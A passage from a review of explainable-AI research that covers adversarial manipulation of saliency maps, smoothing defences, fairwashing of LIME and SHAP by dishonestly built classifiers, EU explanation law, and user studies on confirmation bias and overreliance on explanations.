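| ResNet-18 | Gradient | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47 / 0.62 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 / 0.62 |
| ViT-B16 | Gradient | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93 / 0.29 |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 / 0.29 |

On ResNet-18, the attack changed the explanations little more than noise did, and at the weakest settings noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP scores more than the attack did. Most of the attack's effect on this model is therefore ordinary instability. On the transformer, the attack changed the explanations about twice as much as noise did, even though the transformer's predictions were steadier than ResNet-18's. The percentages also count changes in scale, so if every score rose by half, the explanation would count as 50% changed even though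 the ranking would be the same.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tested three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its heatmaps show how closely each patch of an image matches a phrase such as "bench". The attack was meant to shift the heatmap towards something irrelevant, such as the ground. They report the overlap score between the top patches before and after the attack, and the last column shows this score converted into the approximate share of top patches that remained in the top group.

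| Images | Overlap score | Top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
| COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

This is a real shift on ImageNet but a small one on Flickr30k, so the paper's averages don't support its claim that attackers can manipulate these heatmaps "arbitrarily". No label's probability changed by more than 0.004, but that is weak evidence that the predictions were unchanged. In the paper's own comparison, conventional attacks that did change the predicted label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Babadi and Karimipour provide better evidence in the two cases from that comparison where they checked the label directly. The label stayed the same in both, while the overlap fell to 0.23 in one and 0.50 in the other.

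### Smoothing the explanation

If a steep ripple causes the instability, averaging the gradient over a wider area should remove it. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) makes this case for SmoothGrad. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 reduces the gradient of 100 to 61. Noise of 0.0003 reduces it to about 1, and noise of 0.001 almost eliminates it. The gradient for x₁ remains 1 throughout.

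Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) proposed a cheaper method. When computing the explanation, they replace each ReLU with softplus, a similar function without the kink:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx))

Softplus with a large β is almost identical to a ReLU, and lowering β makes the bend gentler. Their limit on how far the gradient can turn is proportional to β. With β lowered to around 1, the heatmaps of manipulated images again resembled the original heatmaps. They also tested attacks that target the smoothed explanation directly, as an attacker who knows about the smoothing could do. Smoothed explanations were still much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad protected about as well but needed one pass through the network for each noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50, while softplus needed only one pass in total.

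The predictions still come from the original network, so a smoothed explanation describes a slightly different model from the one in use. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that, with a small β, gradient heatmaps looked more like those of Guided Backpropagation. This is a little worrying because Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed when researchers randomised the whole network. Some of the added stability may therefore come from the heatmaps losing information about the model.

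Other researchers have tried to guarantee stability with randomised smoothing, which runs a calculation on many noisy copies of an input and reports the most common result. If one result is common enough, it provably stays the most common for every change to the input below a certain size. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) found that the guarantees for two variants of SmoothGrad were too weak to be useful, but obtained a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet for a simplified, sparse version. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) provides guarantees for individual pixels, so a user can see which parts of a heatmap a small edit could not have changed.

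### Training the network to be smoother

The other approach is to change the network. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) tested three changes when training networks on CIFAR-10: adding weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), replacing ReLU with softplus, and penalizing the size of the Hessian. Each made heatmaps more stable for several explanation methods, and combining them worked best. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. However, the main tests used random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range. Deliberate edits do far more damage than noise, so these results don't show how well the networks would resist an attacker.

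Smoothing and robust training may also partly replace each other. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) attacked gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, smoothed explanations held up better than unsmoothed ones. For networks already trained to have stable explanations, smoothing made little difference, and in some cases it didn't help.

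Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that a network's heatmap can be very stable and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Their training method therefore rewards the network both for keeping its Grad-CAM heatmap steady under attack and for concentrating it on regions that make sense to people. They report a 37% gain in accuracy on attacked images over competing methods, with 16% more training time, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure the quality of the explanations. Training a network to produce plausible heatmaps also makes those heatmaps weaker evidence of sound reasoning when someone later audits the network.

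### Methods that remove features

SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so steep ripples affect it less. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit for Shapley values and several related methods. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of distance between two inputs, and n the number of features. If the method fills in missing features independently of the known ones, then

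distance between the two sets of scores ≤ 2√n × L × distance between the two inputs

A gradient has no such protection, because a limit on how fast the output changes puts no limit on how fast the slope changes.

For the ripple with two features, L is about 100. The limit between the first and third rows of the table is therefore 2√2 × 100 × 0.000314, or about 0.09, while the gradient changes by 200. The true change is even smaller. With a zero baseline, the Shapley value of x₂ is 0 in both rows. In the three-feature example where Integrated Gradients gave a misleading explanation, the Shapley values of x₂ and x₃ never exceed 0.02.

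The guarantee is much weaker for large inputs. The factor 2√n is already 56 for an MNIST digit, and L is hard to compute for a realistic network. The theorem also assumes exact scores, not sampled estimates. Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative and recommend making the model itself smoother. In their experiments on wine-quality data and MNIST, networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values.

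The version of SHAP that estimates missing features from the known ones is less stable. A small change in one feature can change the estimates for all the others, so L in the formula becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the estimates shift. M is zero for independent features. For two normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, M is about 5, so 2BM adds 10 to L if outputs lie between −1 and 1. This version can therefore be more sensitive to small errors in the data when features are strongly correlated.

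### Stable explanations and useful advice

For some models, even a perfect defence would mean giving up another useful property. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider people who want to know how to change their input to get a better decision. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach their goal by a change within their means, the scores point in a direction that achieves it, and robust if the scores vary continuously with the input, without jumps. They prove that for any reasonable goal that depends on the model's output, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

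The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change x by at most 1.

- From x = 0.3, moving up to 1.3 raises the output by 1.6, but moving down to −0.7 raises it by only 0.4. The score has to be positive.
- From x = −0.3, the situation is reversed, and the score has to be negative.

A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between. Anyone at that point gets no direction, even though they could reach the goal by moving either way. For example, SmoothGrad gives a score of 2x, which is zero at x = 0. Only a score that jumps past zero can avoid this.

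In a more practical example, a website accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two are nearly equal, the user could fix the picture by making the background either lighter or darker. For one such picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, and SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, which suggests brightening the whole picture, but that would not increase the contrast.

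The theorem allows both properties for some models, including linear classifiers and any continuous classifier whose accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. But adding a single squared term to a linear model can create the conflict, so Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models that are at all complex. When the two properties conflict, they would give up robustness, because an explanation meant to help someone change a decision is of little use if it doesn't help them change it.

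They also suggest softening the conflict by listing several options instead of giving one set of scores. The website could tell the user that they can either lighten or darken the background. If the picture were slightly different, one option might disappear from the list, but the advice would not switch from one to the other.

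## Can a model be built so that its explanations mislead?

Editing a photograph changes the explanation of one prediction, but whoever trains the model can change the explanations of all its predictions without altering the inputs. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) warned of the risk, and *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examined cases where a company justifies an unfair model with a simpler, fairer-looking one that makes mostly the same decisions. Importance scores can also mislead without a second model.

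LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, many of which are unlike real data. The model's behaviour on those inputs affects no real decision, so accuracy tests on real data don't constrain that behaviour.

Suppose a lender has only two kinds of applicant: 22-year-olds with one year of service at their employer, whom it rejects (output 0), and 60-year-olds with 35 years, whom it approves (output 1). To explain an approval with a younger applicant as the baseline, the SHAP software also runs the model on two mixtures that never apply for a loan. The score of age is

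½ × [1 + f(60, 1) − f(22, 35)]

where f(60, 1) is the output for a 60-year-old with one year of service. The table shows three models that treat every real applicant identically.

| Output for age 22, 35 years of service | Output for age 60, 1 year of service | Score of age | Score of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness requires the scores to sum to 1 but doesn't determine how that total is divided between the features. In this example, the lender could fairly name either age or service, since the two always go together. The scores are more harmful when they assign importance to a feature that has nothing to do with the real decisions.

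### Classifiers that decide by race or gender

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used three data sets to show that a model can be built so that its explanations mislead. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers started with classifiers that used only race for the first two data sets and only gender for the third. They then altered the classifiers to behave the same way on real data but use a harmless "decoy" feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The decoy was an invented column unrelated to race in the first two data sets, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in the third.

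The table shows how often the alteration moved race or gender out of first place in the importance ranking on held-out test cases. The last column shows how often the classifiers altered to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the originals.

| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decision as the original (SHAP versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
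| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a score of −0.42 before the classifier was altered and 0 afterward, while the decoy's score went from 0 to 0.42. Race still determined the decision. The classifiers altered to mislead LIME made the same decisions as the originals in every test case, so comparing decisions would not have revealed the alteration.

The SHAP result is less clear because of the mismatches. If the decoy takes its two values equally often, it agrees with a race-based rule half the time by chance. A 25% mismatch would then mean that the decoy determined the model's output for about half of the real cases in Communities and Crime, so some of the importance SHAP assigned to it was accurate.

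SHAP was also harder to mislead when the classifier used two decoys. Race then stopped being the top-ranked feature in only 67% of cases for COMPAS and 71% for Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, because SHAP spreads the total over several features when no single feature accounts for it, which can leave race ranked first.

Changing the software's settings offered little protection, since the results held across a wide range of neighbourhood widths for LIME and different numbers of background examples for SHAP. Running both methods helped more, because classifiers altered to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, though some altered to mislead SHAP also misled LIME.

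### Heatmaps and gradients

Gradient-based explanations don't rely on the same artificial inputs, but developers can manipulate them too. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet networks so that their heatmaps would, for example, highlight the border of every picture. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. When they targeted Grad-CAM, they met their own criterion for success on 67% to 99.9% of 10,000 images, depending on the network and the kind of change. A deletion test on one network suggested that it still relied on the same pixels as before, and that the pixels in its new heatmap mattered less than random ones. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests, so passing them does not protect against a dishonest developer. However, an attempt to swap one network's heatmaps for "elephant" and "fire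 truck" failed almost completely, and misleading SmoothGrad convincingly lowered top-five accuracy by about 10%.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a more general result. Suppose real data vary in only d directions, although each input has D features. For any classifier there is another that gives identical outputs on all real data, but whose gradient explanation is close to any target the developer chooses:

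average squared difference from the target ≤ d/D

once the scores are scaled to lie between −½ and ½. If MNIST digits varied in 20 directions, the limit would be 20/784, or about 0.026. The reason is that real data determine the slope only in the directions in which they vary, and the other directions make up most of the gradient. In experiments on small images, Anders and colleagues made heatmaps resemble the number 42 while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. They also proposed a defence, which is to discard the part of the gradient that points away from the data. This made explanations much harder to manipulate, but estimating the data's directions for CIFAR-10 took 48 hours on four graphics processors.

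### Choosing a convenient model

A developer can get a convenient explanation without altering a model, by training many models and keeping the one whose importance scores look best. This works because retraining can reorder the features by chance. *X Hacking* (2024) used software that searches for good models automatically, and found several that reversed the apparent effect of a feature and were more accurate than the starting model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) collected the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In one case, a feature ranked first in some models and 11th of 20 in others, although the models were almost equally accurate.

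Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two such automatic tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. They measured the room for manipulation as

1 − (largest share of the good models that agree on any one top-k feature)

and found that H2O left its users considerably more exposed. The measure can miss the case that matters most, though. If every good model ranks income in its top three, the result is 0, which Woźnica and colleagues interpret as no room for manipulation. Yet half of those models might also rank gender in the top three and half might not, so a developer could still choose whether gender appears.

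This practice is harder to prove than altering a model. The developer can present an accurate model with an accurate explanation, and an auditor who sees only that model cannot tell how many others the developer rejected.

### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reran the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that one method would make up for the other's weakness. The combined score identified race in more than 80% of cases until the altered classifier became fairly good at telling artificial inputs from real ones, after which the rate declined gradually.

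This is weak evidence of protection, because each classifier in the test targeted either LIME or SHAP, not both. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need classifiers designed to mislead the combination. Multiplying the two scores can also mislead. For the COMPAS defendant, LIME's score for race was 0 after the change, so the product would be 0 whatever SHAP's score was. Two negative scores would give a positive product, which reverses the apparent direction of the effect.

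A more promising approach is to check explanations using only the model's predictions on real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called AXE. AXE takes the top few features from an explanation, finds the real cases most similar to the explained case on those features alone, and measures how well the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the explained case. If race determines every decision, people of the same race always get the same prediction, while people who share a decoy value get the same prediction only as often as they would by chance. An explanation that names the decoy therefore scores low. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this kind of fairwashing every time.

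Several of the same researchers later turned the idea into an explanation method, which Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rule of Thumb*. The method, RoT, approximates the model's prediction from whichever features happen to be known:

prediction ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)), summed over the known features

G is the starting guess when no features are known, fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much that guess should change once feature j is known, and F converts the total into a probability. The software fits all the fⱼ at once while hiding randomly chosen features, and each fⱼ(xⱼ) is that feature's importance score.

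They rebuilt the altered classifiers of Slack and colleagues and counted how often each method ranked race or gender first.

| Data | Decoys | LIME | RoT, same classifier | SHAP | RoT, same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
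| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |

RoT's results against this particular manipulation are strong because it never runs the model on artificial inputs, so the model's behaviour on them can't affect the scores. But all the classifiers in the test targeted LIME or SHAP, not RoT.

RoT can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, as can the version of SHAP that estimates missing features from the known ones. If a lender's model uses only postcode, and postcode is related to race, RoT can give race a high score. That may suit a regulator looking for unequal outcomes, but it could lead an engineer to look for a race column that the model doesn't use. Because RoT adds up a separate contribution for each feature, it can also miss features that matter only in combination, like the two coins in the earlier example.

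No defence covers every kind of manipulation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews several ways to detect fairwashing and concludes that, in general, nobody can eliminate it.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the problem extends beyond deliberate fraud. They distinguish cooperative situations, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. An engineer debugging her own classifier is in a cooperative situation, while a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who might sue is in an adversarial one.

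Their argument starts from the purpose of a legal duty to explain, which is to let people contest a decision or do better next time. Only a correct explanation serves that purpose. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so someone has to choose among many defensible explanations, and in practice the bank does. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that it controls:

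- the explanation method;
- the method's settings;
- the model itself, among several of similar accuracy;
- the reference data, or baseline.

They back this up with small experiments. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, yet their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient with matching predictions. In another example, changing the reference data from the whole population to one group moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. If a woman's reference data contain only women, for instance, her gender scores zero, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline.

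An outside examiner trying to catch such choices would have to run the model to check whether the explanations fit it, and an examiner who can run the model can test it for discrimination directly. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the bank's explanations. They conclude that in adversarial situations these explanations are either trivial or harmful, and that a society unwilling to give the bank this much discretion should require models simple enough to read.

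The first three steps are convincing, but the last holds only if examiners can run the model, and often they can't. When The Markup, a news organisation, investigated Amazon's product rankings, it had to train a stand-in model on data collected from the website. Rawal and colleagues showed how easily a company could dispute such a result. Two stand-ins were both right 69% of the time, but "the brand is Amazon" had 85% of the total importance in one and 26% in the other. RoT needs only the recorded rankings, and it highlighted both Amazon's own brands and products sold by Amazon. When examiners can't run the model, an explanation they compute from real decisions isn't redundant, and the company can't choose it.

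Direct testing can also be manipulated. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that platforms can change a model's outputs to appear fair without fixing the underlying bias, and proposes that auditors compare those outputs with what they already know. Bordt and colleagues accept that considerable room for manipulation remains even when the examiner has the source code and training data.

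Their advice also suits a regulator better than a customer. Testing thousands of decisions can reveal discrimination, but it doesn't tell an individual applicant what to change. A bank could tell the applicant "we would have approved you with 10,000 euros more income", though it can still choose which of many such true statements to give. A court can check that statement by running the model once, but it can't check the claim that income was 40% of the reason that way.

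Regulators could also reduce the bank's discretion by prescribing the method, settings and reference data in advance. That would remove three of the four choices, but the bank would still choose the model.

### What EU law requires

Bordt and colleagues wrote about a draft of the EU's AI Act and found no general right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law has since become more specific.

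Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 27 February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this requires the company to explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

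The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find that out by rerunning the model with changed data, but generally not from SHAP scores alone.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August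 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender needs to check which timetable is in force.

Neither law prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method, but according to Rawal and colleagues, guidance from the European Medicines Agency recommends measures such as SHAP and LIME for reviewing and monitoring models that people can't read directly. Rawal and colleagues also read Article 74 of the AI Act as giving regulators access to test data and recorded outputs, but not always the ability to run the model on new inputs. Regulators can request the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They may therefore not always be able to do the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend.

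## Do people read explanations as confirming what they already believe?

Readers' existing beliefs can cause an explanation to mislead them even when nobody has manipulated the model or the scores. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits an existing belief. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises a review of the subject by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who considered the bias widespread and largely unintentional. It affects which information people look for, how they interpret ambiguous evidence and what they remember. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) gives the example of a user who studies the reasons that support an intuition and dismisses the caveats.

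Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" for two different habits. One is accepting an explanation because it matches one's own view of the task, as when a doctor trusts a model because it highlights the symptom she would have checked first. The other is taking any explanation as a sign that the model is right. This second habit is often better called overreliance, because the person may have no belief about the case to confirm.

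### Beliefs before and after an explanation

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied how explanations change people's beliefs about individual features. Their first experiment was an investment game with 607 laypeople. Each player saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. Investing left them with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

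Players first decided about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions with a model that predicted whether each borrower would repay, and one group also saw LIME scores for the ten traits, drawn as coloured bars. Finally, both groups decided about the original ten borrowers again, without help. Nobody received feedback at any stage. Bauer and colleagues estimated the weight players gave each trait from how strongly it affected their choices.

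At the start, players gave the most weight to agreeableness. The LIME scores showed that this trait hardly affected the model's predictions, which depended most on competitiveness and patience. Competitiveness lowered predicted repayment and patience raised it, and players already tended to weigh both traits in those directions. The table shows how the scores changed players' weights, beyond any effect of the predictions.

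| Trait | LIME score | Change in weight while players saw the scores | Change after the scores were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Large, negative | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Large, positive | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Near zero | −45% | Not significant |

Players kept what agreed with their earlier beliefs and went back to relying on agreeableness. This looks like confirmation bias, but the scores that confirmed their beliefs were also the largest, so players may simply have remembered the longest bars.

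The explanations also made decisions worse. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 63.1% when players got the model's predictions without explanations, but fell from 60.7% to 57.5% when they got both, and was still only 56.5% in the last stage. The main reason was that players who saw explanations more often refused to invest in very competitive borrowers when the model predicted repayment (46.5% of such cases, compared with 21.2% in the group without explanations). The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so these players were counting it twice. Very competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the others (77.4% against 79.8%).

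The second experiment measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 property professionals, with an average of nearly 14 years in the industry, estimated asking prices for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The professionals used sliders to state how many euros per square metre each feature added or subtracted, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Next they priced eight flats without help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP scores. Then they set the sliders again for the original flats.

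Beliefs moved by an average of 299 euros among those who saw SHAP scores, compared with about 166 euros in each of the other groups. To see what moved them, Bauer and colleagues fitted a formula of this form, with some further controls:

belief afterwards = a × belief before + b × average SHAP score

A score counted as confirming a belief if both had the same sign. The table shows b, the estimated effect of the SHAP score on the final belief.

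| Beliefs | Score contradicts the belief | Score confirms the belief |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low confidence (1 to 3) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High confidence (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

When experts were confident in a belief, scores that confirmed it influenced their final belief three times as much as scores that contradicted it. For example, the Green-voter feature had an average score of 652 euros in districts with many Green voters. That score would add about 290 euros to the final belief of a confident expert who already thought such districts were more expensive, but only about 95 euros if the expert had thought the opposite. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference between confirming and contradicting scores was not statistically significant.

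The professionals also applied their new beliefs to another market. At the end of the experiment, each priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market and no flats in the model's training data. When the flat was in a district with few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP scores gave an average price of 3,140 euros per square metre, compared with 4,752 among those who had worked alone and 5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. When the district had many Green voters, the SHAP group gave the highest average, 6,092, compared with 5,231 among those who had worked alone and 4,600 among those who had seen only predictions, although the evidence for this difference was weaker. These averages come from small groups, since the 153 professionals were split between three conditions and several versions of the flat. The explanations didn't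 make the Chemnitz estimates significantly more or less accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that applying these beliefs to a new market did harm.

### Bias, or sensible distrust of the model?

Bauer and colleagues interpret the unequal weighting as confirmation bias because someone following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, would give a score the same weight whether or not it matched their existing belief. That is true if the person knows how reliable the model is, but an expert who doesn't know can reasonably treat a surprising score as a sign that the model is poor.

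Suppose an expert believes that a feature adds 300 euros, with a standard deviation of s euros to express her uncertainty. She thinks the model's scores are equally likely to be good or meaningless. Good scores miss the true value with a standard deviation of 100 euros, and meaningless ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 600. Bayes' rule then gives a score this weight:

P(scores are good, given this score) × s² / (s² + 100²)

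| Expert's uncertainty (s) | Weight of a score of −500 | Weight of a score of +500 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 euros | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 euros | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The more confident expert gives the confirming score almost three times the weight of the contradicting one, while the less confident expert gives them nearly equal weight. The property professionals showed the same pattern, so their behaviour may have been sensible, given that they knew a good deal about flats and had no feedback on the model's accuracy.

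The investment game is better evidence that people make a mistake, because counting competitiveness twice is wrong whatever a player believed beforehand. Even there, some players may have misunderstood the scores.

### Matching explanations at work

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested the effect of a match in a European public employment agency. Counsellors saw a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, which they could keep or override, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. Wan and colleagues identified seven features that most influenced the counsellors' assessments, including age and a social integration subsidy, and counted how many appeared among the six. They then calculated

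effect = (confidence with a large overlap − confidence with a small overlap) with SHAP − the same difference without SHAP

The subtraction matters because cases with familiar features may be easier to assess anyway. The effect was 0.28 points for at least four shared features versus none, but only 0.03 for at least four versus two or fewer. A match therefore made counsellors more confident, though usually not by much. The study inferred the counsellors' beliefs from assessments they made after seeing the model's estimate, so some of those beliefs may have come from the model.

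For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Ten said that the SHAP chart matched their clinical reasoning. One expected the blood marker NT-proBNP to matter most and said of the chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Twelve ranked SHAP first among three types of explanation, and 11 said it helped them trust the predictions.

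These interviews don't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a bad explanation, because everyone saw the same patient, two cardiologists had checked the explanations for plausibility beforehand, and nobody saw a faulty model. The clinicians also weren't always satisfied when an explanation matched what they believed. Ten participants found another explanation, a simple rule with just two laboratory values, too obvious to add much, and one said, "I already knew that."

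*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews user studies and reports that moderately detailed explanations raised trust when a decision violated people's expectations but had little effect when it met them. Someone who already agrees with a decision may not need an explanation.

### Taking any explanation as a good sign

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations make people believe predictions they have no opinion about. In each test, 50 online participants saw a photograph with an explanation of a model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. Most tests used bird species that laypeople would struggle to identify, and the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes.

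The study compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmap is part of how it makes predictions. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches of training images and present those comparisons as the explanation.

| Images | Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
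|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds | BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds | ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants accepted 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but participants had no belief about the bird to confirm. They may have assumed that models are usually right. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't determine how much of the acceptance the explanations caused. Kim and colleagues left that group out because, without class names, it would have had no relevant information, but its answers would still have shown how often people accept a prediction by default.

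The gap between the two columns is more informative, because a general tendency to say yes raises both. For Grad-CAM on birds, the gap was only 5 points, so people found the heatmaps convincing almost as often for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible predictions and had to choose the correct one, so always saying yes was no longer an advantage. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing.

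Studies of other kinds of explanation disagree about how persuasive explanations are. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judging news articles became more confident after reading an AI system's explanations, even when its predictions differed from the reference labels. But in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), schedulers welcomed the explanations but did not accept significantly more recommendations or become more confident.

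### How bad models win trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, used people's beliefs about which features a model should use in order to make them trust a bad one. Their explanations were short sets of if-then rules that approximate a whole model, rather than importance scores. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should consider when it advises judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

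The researchers also wrote three sets of rules that each reproduced 97% to 99% of the classifier's predictions. Forty-one of the original students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of these sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
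| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four features | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is very large. The deception works because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender, so rules that omit both can still predict nearly all of the classifier's decisions.

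The students' standard was reasonable, and rejecting a bail model because it uses race is hardly a bias. But they mistakenly assumed that rules matching a model's predictions also name the features it uses, and they could not have detected this mistake from the rules. In a follow-up, six other participants could ask for separate rules by race and gender, and only one trusted the classifier. That group is tiny, but asking directly about the suspected feature is the obvious remedy.

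An explanation can create unjustified trust even if everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts every Black male law graduate will fail the bar exam and every other graduate will pass. Because most graduates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than predicting a pass for everyone (94.8%).

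Participants reviewed eight candidates with the model's decisions and judged whether each would pass. Correll and colleagues randomly assigned them to three conditions:

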